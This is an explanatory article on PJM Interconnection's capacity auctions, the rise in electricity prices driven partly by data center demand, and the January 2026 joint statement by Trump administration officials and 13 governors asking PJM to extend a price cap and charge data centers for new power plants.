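# The Trump Administration and PJM-State Governors' Joint Push on Electricity Prices, January 2026

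## How PJM prices power supply and why bills rose before January 2026

On 16 January 2026, two members of President Donald Trump's cabinet and the governors of 13 states published a joint list of requests to PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States. In this non-binding Statement of Principles, they sought mainly to slow the rise in electricity prices and to make data centers, the large computing sites behind artificial intelligence, pay for the new power plants they need. Most of the requests concerned PJM's market for capacity, which is a commitment to be available to produce power or cut demand when the grid needs it. Customers pay for capacity separately from the electricity they use, and its price had risen more than elevenfold within three auctions. In December 2025, PJM secured less capacity than its reliability standard requires for the first time.

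### Who runs PJM and who regulates it

PJM directs the high-voltage grid and runs the wholesale power markets for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. Six of them lie in the east (New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia), four in the Midwest (Ohio, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois) and three farther south (Kentucky, Tennessee and North Carolina). The company dates from 1927 and also plans new transmission lines (PJM, 2025). Other companies, most of them PJM members, own the lines and power stations.

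A board of nine voting managers and the company's president, who has no vote, governs PJM. According to PJM's *Governance* page, board members may have no financial stake in any company that trades in its markets, and the Members Committee elects them for staggered three-year terms. PJM says the committee votes by sector and elects board members by simple majority. The five sectors are generation owners, transmission owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and other suppliers. One representative from each sector and three board members pick the candidates (PJM, 2025). State governments have no sector, so governors have no direct vote in board elections.

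The federal government and the states share authority over electricity prices. PJM can change its tariff, the rulebook for its markets and transmission service, only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepts the change. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) notes that retail charges are based mainly on rates approved by state regulators, although some states let competing suppliers sell at market prices.

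A load-serving entity (LSE) is a utility or supplier that buys power in PJM's market for the people and businesses who use it. The board wrote in PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) that PJM can set terms for LSEs, but the states decide how those terms apply to individual retail customers, and PJM cannot order a retail customer to cut its demand. PJM can therefore charge an LSE for capacity, but the state decides whether a data center or a household ends up paying.

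### How the base auction sets a price

PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* page compares capacity with a shopping mall's parking lot, which has enough spaces for the busiest day even though many stand empty the rest of the year. Similarly, each LSE must have enough capacity to meet its customers' demand plus a reserve. It can own power plants, sign contracts with other owners, pay customers to use less at critical times, or rely on the capacity PJM buys at auction. The main auction is the base auction, formally the Base Residual Auction, which covers one delivery year, from 1 June to 31 May.

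PJM starts by forecasting demand, and for 2027/2028 it expected consumption to peak at 164,579 MW. Its reliability standard allows for a supply shortage about once in ten years, and PJM calculated that meeting it would require plants with a combined rated output 20 percent above the peak. Because plants deliver less than their rated output on the worst days, PJM credits each one only with the share it expects to count on. This credit averaged 77.2 percent across the region. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.772 gives a factor of about 0.926, and applying that factor to the peak gives a reliability requirement of 152,400 MW. The requirement is lower than the peak only because it counts discounted megawatts. Langbein (2025) presented these figures to a committee of PJM's members in *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results*.

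PJM draws a demand curve on behalf of buyers, who do not bid in the auction themselves. The curve sets the highest price PJM will pay for each quantity of capacity. It slopes downward, so PJM pays more when supply falls short of the requirement and less when there is plenty. PJM bases the curve's prices on the estimated cost of building a standard new power plant. Prices are in dollars per megawatt-day ($/MW-day), the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day.

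The curve can be very steep. Energy Central's *Panels Debate PJM Capacity Market Design at OPSI Annual Meeting* describes a version for 2026/2027, which PJM later replaced, that set the price at $696 for 145,774 MW or less and at zero for 149,455 MW. A 2.5 percent increase in capacity would therefore have cut the price from its maximum to zero. On a curve that steep, a modest change in the forecast or a few plant closures can change the price substantially.

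Power plant owners state the price at which they would commit each plant. PJM limits the offers of existing plants because, under its market-power test, a few large suppliers could push up the price. It then accepts offers from the cheapest upward until they meet the demand curve, and pays every accepted offer the same clearing price. In a simple example from Canary Media, a wind turbine offers at $30 and a coal plant at $150. If PJM needs both, both receive $150. If there are too few offers to meet the requirement, the demand curve can set the price at or near the curve's upper limit. If power lines cannot carry enough cheap capacity into an area, that area has its own, higher clearing price.

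PJM pays old and new plants the same price for capacity. This is meant to reward whoever can supply capacity and to signal when more is worth building, but it also means that existing plants receive most of any price increase. In the December 2025 auction, new plants and upgrades supplied 774 MW of the 134,479 MW that PJM bought, or 0.6 percent.

Each capacity commitment lasts one year, and PJM designed the auction to take place three years ahead, which would leave some time to build new supply if the price is high. Power Magazine reported that PJM originally planned the 2025/2026 auction for May 2022 but suspended it while FERC considered new rules. PJM held it in July 2024, ten months before the capacity had to be ready. PJM aims to return to a three-year lead time in May 2027, with the auction for 2030/2031.

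### Four auctions, from surplus to shortfall

The table below draws on PJM's reports on the four auctions: *2024/2025 RPM Base Residual Auction Results*, *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The reserve margin is the amount by which the rated output of the capacity secured exceeds forecast peak demand.

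| Delivery year | Time between auction and delivery | Price in most of PJM ($/MW-day) | Total value | Reserve margin (target) | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | about 17 months | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (14.7%) | 5.7 points above target |
| 2025/2026 | about 10 months | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | 0.7 points above target |
| 2026/2027 | about 10 months | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (19.1%) | 139 MW above requirement |
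| 2027/2028 | about 18 months | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.8% (20.0%) | 6,623 MW below requirement |

The total value is the capacity bought times the price. At these prices, it overstates what consumers pay, because some load-serving entities own plants or hold contracts that shield them from the auction price.

Most of the increase came in the July 2024 auction, when the price rose ninefold. PJM pointed to several changes since the previous auction: forecast peak demand was 3,243 MW higher, the target reserve margin had risen by about three percentage points, owners had retired plants or planned to, and new rules had changed how much credit each kind of plant earned. The new rules make the megawatt figures for the two years hard to compare. Prices were even higher in two zones with limited transmission, reaching $466.35 in the Baltimore zone and $444.26 in the Dominion zone, which covers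 much of Virginia.

A year later, the surplus had nearly vanished. PJM reported 139 MW more capacity than required for 2026/2027, but Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, disputed that figure. Its July *Market Monitor Report* (2025) found that the auction itself fell 208.7 MW short, and that PJM reached a surplus only by adding 347.7 MW of excess capacity held by utilities that supply themselves outside the auction.

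In the December 2025 auction, PJM secured 145,777 MW against a requirement of 152,400 MW, even with the self-supplying utilities included. PJM's *Markets* page describes this as the first shortfall since the auction began in 2007. It gives the gap as 6,517 MW, after subtracting the demand that customers have promised to cut when prices rise.

Almost all of the change from surplus to shortfall came from the demand side. PJM's capacity requirement grew by 6,295 MW in one auction cycle, while the capacity it secured fell by 467 MW. About 4,800 MW of the increase came from a higher forecast peak, and about 1,500 MW came from a larger reserve requirement for each megawatt of peak demand. Data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW rise in the forecast peak, and Monitoring Analytics (2026) estimated their effect on the three most recent auctions at $23.1 billion.

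A shortfall this large does not mean blackouts will follow, since PJM would still have a reserve of 14.8 percent. PJM executive Stu Bresler expected the system to come very close to the one-in-ten-years standard by the time the delivery year arrived. PJM was counting on a lower demand forecast, on some plants postponing retirement, and on plants that can run in winter but had not won a year-round commitment. It also planned a smaller follow-up auction for February 2027. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a smaller gap, though all were still forecasts at the time.

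The prices for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 were also at a temporary cap, part of a price collar that FERC had approved for those two years. PJM estimated that the December price would have reached $529.80 without the cap. The next auction, in July 2026, again cleared at the cap, then $325, and PJM (2026) reported a shortfall of 6,831 MW.

### From the auction to a household bill

Suppose a household is responsible for 3 kW, or 0.003 MW, of peak demand. A year of capacity then costs:

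- at the 2024/2025 price, 0.003 MW × $28.92 × 365 days = about $32;
- at the 2027/2028 price, 0.003 MW × $333.44 × 365 days = about $365.

At the prices in between, the household pays about $296 for capacity in 2025/2026 and $360 in 2026/2027. Its monthly capacity cost rises from less than $3 to about $30 over the whole period.

The example is simplified. The $28.92 price applied to most of PJM, but New Jersey and the Philadelphia area paid $53.60 in 2024/2025, which makes their starting cost about $59 a year. The $333.44 price applied throughout PJM. The calculation also charges for the full 3 kW, whereas applying the 0.926 factor in the reliability requirement would reduce the 2027/2028 figure to about $338. It assumes that the LSE buys all its capacity at the auction price and passes the cost on immediately, though an LSE may have its own plants or older contracts. An older customer guide,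 Constellation's *PJM Capacity Market Results 2020/21*, explains that a customer's capacity cost depends on their peak use in the previous summer, but household tariffs commonly fold the charge into a price per kilowatt-hour, so customers don't see it separately.

Capacity is still a minority of the bill. Wholesale costs also include energy and transmission, and retail bills add local wires and other charges. In the first eleven months of 2024, capacity made up $3.67 of the $55.34 wholesale cost per megawatt-hour, or 6.6 percent. In the same months of 2025, it made up $12.58 of $81.59, or 15.4 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics' December *Market Monitor Report* (2025). The 2025 figure averages five months at the old capacity price and six at the new one. From June to December, capacity cost more than transmission every month, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of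 the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The price of energy rose by more in dollars than that of capacity, from $32.27 to $48.54 per megawatt-hour.

The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2025) estimated that a household using 650 kWh a month would pay between $134.92 and $190.62 a month from June 2025, depending on its utility. At that year's capacity price, the 3 kW household in the example pays $24.63 a month for capacity, which would be roughly 13 to 18 percent of such a bill. A year earlier, the share would have been 3 to 4 percent. Both ranges assume 3 kW, and a home with heavy air conditioning could be well above that.

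### Retail prices in 2025

Customers begin paying the prices set in a capacity auction when its delivery year starts. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, the high capacity prices began to affect new supply contracts in June 2025, at the start of the 2025/2026 delivery year. New Jersey's bills rose that month by 17 to 20 percent, or $22.67 to $28.02 for a household using 650 kWh. The state's regulator named PJM's capacity auction as the main cause. New Jersey's utilities pass the cost of supply on to customers without making a profit on it.

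Federal data show the same jump. Average residential prices in June 2025 were 21 percent higher than a year earlier in New Jersey and 23.3 percent higher in Washington, D.C., compared with 6.6 percent nationally, Smart Cities Dive reported. Increases were smaller in other parts of PJM. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress found that the average household's annual bill rose 9.8 percent from 2024 to 2025 in Pennsylvania, from $1,740 to $1,910, and 7.3 percent in Virginia. West Virginia's increase of 5.4 percent was slightly below the national figure of 5.8 percent. The 2025 totals include estimates for the last four months. Such differences between states are to be expected, since an LSE with its own power plants buys less power at the auction price.

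By January 2026, households were paying only the first of the three high prices. PJM had already held the auctions that set the other two, $329.17 starting in June 2026 and $333.44 starting in June 2027. Together, the two increases would add about $70 a year to what the household in the example was paying when the governors signed.

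## The statement of 16 January 2026 and the governors who signed it

Governors had been writing to PJM about its capacity prices for more than a year before the White House joined them. The governors of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, all Democrats, sent a joint letter on 25 October 2024 (Shapiro, 2025), three months after the auction in which the price rose ninefold. They complained that developers had proposed large amounts of new capacity but that many projects had waited years for PJM (Illinois Governor's Office, *Governors of Illinois, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, and Delaware Issue Joint Letter*). They also wanted a lower price cap before the next auction. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, followed with a legal complaint that December, which led to the price collar.

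### From the first letter to the White House

Republican governors joined the effort in 2025. That June, the National Governors Association brought staff from all 13 governors' offices together in Washington. The association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* describes three ideas from the meeting: a say for states in choosing two members of PJM's board, a technical conference, and a permanent forum for the governors. In July, seven Democratic and two Republican governors wrote to PJM about the board seats, and Ohio's Mike DeWine, a Republican, sent a separate letter in support.

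The conference drew more than 500 people to Philadelphia on 22 September 2025. Shapiro opened it by warning that Pennsylvania and other states might have to look for alternatives to PJM, as the Pennsylvania Governor's Office recounted in *After Historic Summit in Philadelphia, States Launch PJM Governors Collaborative*. That week, 11 governors signed a statement of intent to form the PJM Governors' Collaborative to develop joint positions and coordinate their work at PJM and FERC. The New Jersey Governor's Office lists the 11, who include the governors of every PJM state except Kentucky and West Virginia.

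Meanwhile, PJM was running an accelerated consultation on data centers and other large loads, called a Critical Issue Fast Path. The governors of Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia backed one of the 12 proposals, together with the data center industry's trade group and two utility companies. PJM's members voted down all 12 on 19 November, which left the decision to the board. Two weeks later, the governors of several PJM states (2025) complained about the vote in a letter to the board. Six governors signed the letter, which also asked for an extension of the price cap, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Murphy Joins Group of Bipartisan Governors to Request Price Cap Extension* (2025).

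An aide to Shapiro said that the two sides had talked for months, but that the White House had proposed the meeting, the signing and its support for the price cap all within the previous week (Kramer, 2026, *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices*). Shapiro had made his attendance conditional on that support. The aide said the auction for 15-year contracts was the White House's idea. But PJM's tariff already allowed a backstop procurement if three consecutive auctions fell short, and a group of power and technology companies had proposed a framework for such a procurement during the consultation.

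### The 13 signers

Eight Democratic and five Republican governors signed the statement. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed for the National Energy Dominance Council (NEDC), the White House body they lead as chair and vice-chair. The table also shows which governors had taken part in the earlier joint efforts.

| State | Governor | Party | October 2024 letter | July 2025 letter | Collaborative, September 2025 | December 2025 letter |
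|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Matt Meyer | Democrat | Predecessor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | JB Pritzker | Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indiana | Mike Braun | Republican | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kentucky | Andy Beshear | Democrat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maryland | Wes Moore | Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan | Gretchen Whitmer | Democrat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
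| New Jersey | Phil Murphy | Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Carolina | Josh Stein | Democrat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ohio | Mike DeWine | Republican | No | Own letter | Yes | No |
| Pennsylvania | Josh Shapiro | Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee | Bill Lee | Republican | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virginia | Glenn Youngkin | Republican | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| West Virginia | Patrick Morrisey | Republican | No | No | No | No |

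West Virginia's governor had not joined any of the four earlier efforts, although his state took part in the Philadelphia conference. Six governors had signed the December letter, so the January statement more than doubled the number publicly asking for a longer price cap.

Some governors signed with reservations. In a letter to PJM the same day, the Governors of Illinois and New Jersey (2026) welcomed the cap and the plan to charge data centers, but wanted assurance that PJM would carry out the principles without holding back clean energy. They also repeated their demand for more state influence at PJM.

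### When and where they signed

Accounts differ on whether the Statement dates from 15 or 16 January. Burgum, Wright, Shapiro and most others dated their signatures 15 January on the signed text from the White House National Energy Dominance Council (2026), and two signatures are dated the 16th. The officials made the Statement public around midday on Friday the 16th, the date PJM and the governors have used since. The Department of Energy's fact sheet, *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), came out on the 16th but contains the phrase "Today, January 15", so staff had probably prepared the papers for the 15th. *Governor Shapiro's Remarks on Securing Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap* quotes him at the event on the 16th referring to a text "we're about to sign today". He may have signed twice, or used a page dated the 15th.

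The ceremony took place in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House. CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill* names Governors Shapiro, Moore and Youngkin as attending. The Washington Examiner's *Trump unveils plan to shift power costs to AI data centers* (2026) lists their three states. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, also attended.

Several accounts add DeWine. Before the event, Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) carried a report, based on anonymous sources, that he was on the list. The Times Observer's *Pa. part of deal with PJM* reprinted a version of Pennsylvania's press release in which he signed at the event. The version now on the state's website, *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*, omits his name from that sentence. Shapiro's staff probably worked from the expected guest list and corrected the text later.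 DeWine did sign the Statement, as the Ohio Governor's Office (2026) confirmed to PJM's board in February, but he was probably not at the event.

Early headlines called the governors "northeastern", although the 13 PJM states reach west to Illinois and south to Tennessee, and the Census Bureau places only New Jersey and Pennsylvania in the Northeast. The label seems to have come from Bloomberg News (2026), which broke the story on 15 January, before the list of signers was public. Maruf and Maher's CNN report, *Trump and northeastern governors push for massive electricity auction*, credited Bloomberg and used the same label. By Friday evening, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026) referred to the governors of every PJM state. The administration used "Mid-Atlantic", which also leaves out much of the region.

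### The requests and the board's decision the same afternoon

PJM's board was about to announce its own decision on data centers. According to PJM (2026), the board had discussed a draft letter on 8 January. On the 16th it met online at about 3 p.m., a few hours after the White House event, and approved the letter with one abstention. PJM's *Board of Managers Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the meeting lasted about 45 minutes. That left the board little time for a considered reply to the governors. It could have adjusted the letter's wording at the last minute, but most of its plan came from the consultation in which several of the governors had taken part.

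The Statement has seven headings, of which six contain requests to PJM and one contains a promise by the governors. The table combines a summary by the National Governors Association, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in *US Data Center Demand* (2026), and the board's letter.

| What the signers wanted | Who must act | What PJM's board said the same day |
|---|---|---|
| A backstop auction by September 2026, with 15 years of price certainty for new plants | PJM files rules; FERC approves them | Staff should design a backstop procurement and speed it up. The board set no auction date or contract length. |
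| Auction costs charged to LSEs with new data centers that have neither obtained their own new capacity nor agreed to cut demand; any remainder to LSEs that are still short of capacity | PJM files rules; FERC approves them | Staff should consider charging LSEs that are short because demand has grown in their areas. |
| The price collar extended to 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 | PJM files the extension; FERC approves it | No decision yet. The board requested comments by 30 January. |
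| A demand forecast that counts new large loads only if they have made a firm financial commitment | PJM, with data from utilities | Improvements for the 2027 forecast, including state review and checks for duplicate requests. |
| Faster studies of plants waiting to connect, with a target of 150 days or less | PJM; FERC approves any tariff changes | A new fast track by August 2026 for up to ten large projects a year. |
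| A reformed capacity market in time for the May 2027 auction | PJM files rules; FERC approves them | An analysis in the first half of 2026, then a work plan. The board set no date for new rules. |
| Retail rates that pass backstop costs on to new data centers (the governors' own promise) | States | LSEs may decide how to divide the costs among customers, consistent with state law. |

News reports and legal analyses differed on how far apart the two sides were. In *White House, states plunge into power market politics*, Behr (2026) described PJM as pushing back. Hug (2026), in *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*, found many of the recommendations broadly consistent with the board's letter. The board agreed that most of these subjects needed action but committed to much less than the signers wanted. It postponed the decision on the price collar. It also wanted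 PJM's members to discuss the design of the backstop procurement, while the signers thought further consultation unnecessary and wanted PJM to file new rules quickly.

The board also went beyond the Statement with its "connect and manage" plan, under which new large loads that bring no new supply would have to cut their demand before PJM called on customers who are paid to cut theirs. The Statement contains no such program, though it would exempt data centers from the backstop costs if they agree to cut demand. The board declined to limit how many data centers could connect.

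### What the governors promised

The governors agreed to use "all available authorities" to have their state utility commissions design suitable rate classes. A rate class is a group of customers who pay under the same pricing rules. A separate class for data centers lets a utility charge them for the backstop plants without adding the cost to household bills. The commitment applies to new data centers that have neither obtained their own capacity nor agreed to cut demand.

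The governors set no deadline for the new rates and promised only to deal with backstop costs, so households would still pay their share of high prices in the base auction. Utility commissions, rather than governors, approve retail rates, and in some states a change may require a new law.

In February, PJM's interim president, David Mills (2026), told Pritzker and Murphy that it was up to the states to divide costs among retail customers, and that approving sites and permits for new plants was "firmly in the states' hands". On 5 May, Mills (2026) quoted the promise in full in a letter to all the governors. He warned that if states had no rules in place when PJM ran the procurement, the costs could fall on other customers. Uncertainty about who would pay could also lead to protests at FERC and keep bidders away.

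Two of the governors who made the promise soon left office. LevittownNow's *Pres. Trump's Admin, Gov. Shapiro, States Push Grid Operator for Reforms* (2026) noted that Youngkin's term ended the day after the event. Murphy's ended the following week. Their Democratic successors, Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill, had not signed the Statement, but Mills addressed them in May as if they had.

Neither disowned the Statement. On 9 April, Spanberger joined a PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) letter calling on PJM to design the backstop in line with the Statement and to make data centers pay for it. By then, Virginia's utility commission had developed a separate rate class for data centers, the kind of measure the governors had promised. Spanberger had also signed legislation to protect customers from the cost of new energy infrastructure, according to *Governor Spanberger Joins Bipartisan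 Group of Governors Continuing to Push PJM* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2026).

In *Statement by Governor-elect Mikie Sherrill on Governors' Principles for PJM*, Sherrill (2026) called the principles "a good first step" and supported both the price cap and charging data centers for new plants. She did not sign the April letter, but later that month she wrote in *Statement by Governor Sherrill on FERC Approval of PJM Price Collar* (Sherrill, 2026) that she had supported the effort to extend the collar. New Jersey and Virginia signed the next letter from the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026), on 24 June, in which the governors again urged PJM to carry out the Statement.

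### A request without legal force

The signers could not order PJM to do any of this. President Trump had used executive orders on other energy matters, but this time the administration chose a non-binding text, as the law blog Gravel2Gavel pointed out. Officials described it inconsistently. Wright spoke of "our directives" in the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026). Burgum's description of the plan as "essentially guidance", quoted in Energy Connects' *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom*, is the accurate one.

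PJM did not help draft the Statement, and the White House did not invite it to the event. The trade association Advanced Energy United noted that PJM was not obliged to adopt the proposal. Hug described two ways to turn the requests into rules. PJM could propose changes to its own tariff, which FERC accepts if it finds them just and reasonable. Otherwise, FERC or another party could start a case under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act to force a change, which is harder because FERC must first find that the existing rules are unjust or unreasonable.

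The signers still had a lot of influence. PJM depends on state approvals for new plants and lines, and Shapiro had already threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM. Swett praised the "historic agreement" at FERC's meeting on 22 January, which suggested that she would be receptive to a filing along these lines. However, she has only one of five votes, and FERC has to judge each filing on its legal merits. By 9 March, Mills (2026) was telling DeWine that PJM was already working on many of the requests.

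### The $15 billion of new power plants

The administration's departments gave different explanations of the $15 billion figure attached to the announcement. The Department of Energy wrote that the governors and the administration were urging PJM to strengthen the grid "by building more than $15 billion of reliable baseload power generation", meaning plants that can run around the clock. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) described an agreement with several states to advance projects worth that amount, and claimed that "a coalition of leading technology companies has committed to funding" them. The department named no companies or projects.

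The figure is best understood as an estimate of what the auction might produce. An anonymous White House official had told Bloomberg News the day before that the contracts would support about $15 billion of new plants if PJM agreed to the plan. No technology company signed the Statement, and PJM had not yet designed the auction in which companies were supposed to bid. Industrial Info's *White House Meeting Calls for PJM Emergency Power Auction* noted that the Department of Energy had given no details.

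Bloomberg reported that the money could add as much as 7.5 gigawatts, which works out to $2,000 per kilowatt. At the December auction's average credit of 77.2 percent, 7.5 gigawatts would count as only about 5,800 MW, less than the auction's shortfall of 6,623 MW.

In a separate, later document, the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, participating technology companies agreed to pay the full cost of the new power supply and delivery equipment built for their data centers, whether or not they use it. The Governors' Collaborative endorsed the pledge in its April letter.

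## Why Republicans and Democrats signed the same text

The signers disagreed about why electricity had become expensive and which kinds of power plant PJM needed. But rising bills were a political danger to both parties, and few governors wanted to turn data centers away. In his February reply to Pritzker and Murphy, Mills wrote that governors were inviting data centers for the economic benefits while facing the price increases that the new demand caused. Charging technology companies for new plants offered both parties a way to address rising bills while still accepting data centers.

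### What the administration wanted

The administration wanted data centers built quickly. At the signing, Burgum told reporters that artificial intelligence would transform every industry and that the country had to power it "in the race that we are in against China", according to AP's *White House and Governors Pressure Grid Operator to Boost Power* (2026). The Department of the Interior listed "the rapid expansion of data-center development" among the agreement's aims.

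The plan focused especially on new gas plants, according to Axios' *Trump, governors push tech companies to pay for rising power costs*. In its fact sheet, the Department of Energy counted coal, natural gas and nuclear plants as reliable and criticized policies that favored wind and solar.

Republicans also faced midterm elections in November 2026, and several PJM states are swing states. The Washington Examiner noted that Trump had promised before taking office to halve prices, but electricity prices rose 6.7 percent in the year to December 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Reuters' *White House seeks emergency power auction for largest US electric grid* (2026) linked the plan to his fear that inflation would lose Republicans votes. Colman and Siegel (2026), in *Trump launches bid to tame electricity prices in the Northeast*, also saw the plan as an attempt to keep energy costs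 from holding back data center construction, one of the strongest parts of the economy.

That week, Trump posted that he never wanted Americans to pay higher bills "because of Data Centers". But the day before the event, Wright told an energy conference that data centers were "not the problem" and blamed Democratic states with targets for cutting emissions, Kramer reported.

The requests could not lower anyone's bill before the November midterms, so the most the administration could gain by then was credit for acting. A longer price cap would affect bills only from June 2028, and new plants take years to build. PJM had already set the higher capacity price that customers would start paying in June 2026.

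### What the Democratic governors wanted

Shapiro made a longer price cap his condition for signing, and he presented the event as a victory for his own policy. In a release from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, he said he was glad that the White House was "following Pennsylvania's lead". Kramer described both Shapiro and Moore as possible presidential candidates in 2028, so each had a personal interest in winning something from Trump. But they had complained about PJM long before the White House took an interest.

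Moore wanted to protect households. The Maryland Governor's Office said the plan would freeze capacity costs until the end of the decade and charge data centers for new plants through special utility rates. Moore complained of "an energy market that blocks new supply". At the White House, he called for a strategy that included solar, wind and nuclear power. Hug contrasted this with the administration's emphasis on fossil fuels.

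North Carolina's Josh Stein was warmer toward the administration. In *Governor Stein Advocates for Lower Electricity Costs* (North Carolina Governor's Office, 2026), he applauded the Department of Energy for the initiative and said data centers must "pay their fair share". PJM serves only parts of northeastern North Carolina, so he had less at stake than Shapiro or Moore.

### What the Republican governors wanted

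Youngkin had supported a longer price cap before the White House did. He signed the December letter in which Shapiro, Meyer and colleagues (2025) asked PJM to keep the collar for one more auction. At the January event, he called the situation a "massive, massive crisis".

DeWine explained his signature in a letter to PJM's board on 13 February. He wrote that Ohio needed affordable, reliable power from a "well-designed, competitive market" to attract business and bring manufacturing back to the United States. Like the Democrats, he also wanted to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. The Ohio Governor's Office listed what the state had already done:

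- Ohio had approved rates from the utility AEP Ohio that make data centers pay for the infrastructure they require.
- A new law, House Bill 15, shortened permitting for power plants and made it easier for data centers to use power generated on their own sites.
- DeWine had announced a $100 million fund, without taxpayers' money, for natural gas and nuclear infrastructure.

Developers had applied to build more than 5,000 MW of gas plants in Ohio since January 2025. DeWine could therefore support both the administration's preference for gas and nuclear power and the Democrats' position on costs.

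Morrisey wanted West Virginia to sell more power. In April, he signed a law that aims to more than triple the state's generating capacity to 50 GW by 2050 and keep its coal plants running until then. *West Virginia embraces the data center boom* (Aton, 2026) quotes him as saying that grid operators were "starving for states to step up". A year earlier, he had promoted a bill to let coal and gas plants supply data centers, and linked it to competition with China, according to *Governor Patrick Morrisey Calls on Legislature to Support President Trump's Energy Agenda* (West Virginia Governor's Office).

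A commentary in MetroNews' *White House, Governors Call Out PJM on Data Center Costs* (2026) explained why the Statement suited West Virginia. Many of the state's utilities own their plants, which largely protects their customers from auction prices, and some can earn money from spare capacity when prices rise. Fifteen-year contracts could pay for new plants in the state, bringing jobs and tax revenue. The commentator, a former policy director at the utility American Electric Power, was not speaking for Governor Morrisey, but his argument fits the law Morrisey later signed.

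Indiana's Mike Braun focused on utilities. In March, he said they had to provide reliable electricity but could not do it "on the backs of ratepayers" (Thorp, 2026, *Braun touts efforts to bring down energy costs following session*). He also wrote to PJM that month about its governance and the importance of letting utilities supply themselves outside the base auction, according to PJM's reply (2026). In July 2025, Tennessee's Bill Lee had already supported the governors' request for a say in choosing board members.

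Some Republicans in the region opposed the price cap. Pennsylvania state senator Gene Yaw told FERC in March that a uniform cap across PJM would be counterproductive, and repeated the objection to PJM in May. Yaw (2026) blamed states such as Virginia and Maryland, saying they courted data centers while their renewable energy targets and carbon charges drove out plants that can run on demand.

### Did plant closures raise prices?

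The Department of Energy blamed high prices on the closure of coal, gas and nuclear plants. It claimed that PJM had "forced" nearly 17 GW of baseload plants offline, but dated the closures to 2020 to 2025 in one place and to "the Biden years" in another. Joe Biden was president from January 2021 to January 2025, so the longer period also includes the last full year of Trump's first term and most of the first year of his second.

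The 17 GW of closures outpaced the long-term average only if they all happened under Biden. That would be about 4.3 GW a year over four years, compared with about 2.8 GW a year if they were spread over six. The department also counted 60 GW of past and planned closures from 2011 to 2028, or about 3.3 GW a year, but that total covers all kinds of plants, so the comparison is rough.

Power plant owners decide which plants close, and PJM cannot order a closure. An owner who plans to close a plant must notify PJM, which checks whether the grid can manage without it. PJM can offer to pay the owner to keep the plant open temporarily.

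Owners had commercial reasons to close plants. The capacity price in most of PJM fell from $140 per MW-day for 2021/2022 to about $29 for 2024/2025, according to a PJM (2026) presentation to Indiana regulators. Government policy probably contributed too. DeWine had opposed a Biden-era rule on fossil fuel plants because he expected it to speed up closures, and PJM shared that concern, according to the Ohio Governor's Office's *DeWine, Husted Oppose Federal Rule That Would Endanger Ohio Energy Grid*. In February 2026, Mills asked Illinois and New Jersey to use the exceptions in their laws to delay retirements. If policy forced plants to close, federal and state governments were responsible rather than PJM.

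Closures helped push up the price in July 2024, when PJM named them as one of several causes. They accounted for little of the shortfall in December 2025, because the capacity PJM secured had barely changed while its requirement had grown. The department also complained that PJM was buying nearly 10 percent less capacity than three auctions earlier, but part of that drop came from the change in how PJM credits each plant.

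### How much data centers added

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centers add to the cost of each auction by recalculating the cost without them in the demand forecast. For 2026/2027, it attributed $7.27 billion of the final $16.1 billion, or about 45 percent, to existing and expected data centers, an increase of 82.1 percent over the cost without them.

The table combines the monitor's estimates with figures from Utility Dive and Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). The 2025/2026 estimate is the monitor's $23.1 billion total for the first three auctions minus the amounts for the other two.

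| Delivery year | Total cost | Due to data centers | Share | Cost without data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/2027 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | $8.9 billion |
| 2027/2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/2029 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | $10.1 billion |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% | $34.2 billion |

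These amounts are large because data centers raise the price of all capacity, including the capacity other customers need. "This is a cost being imposed on all customers", the monitor's president, Joe Bowring, said in Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*.

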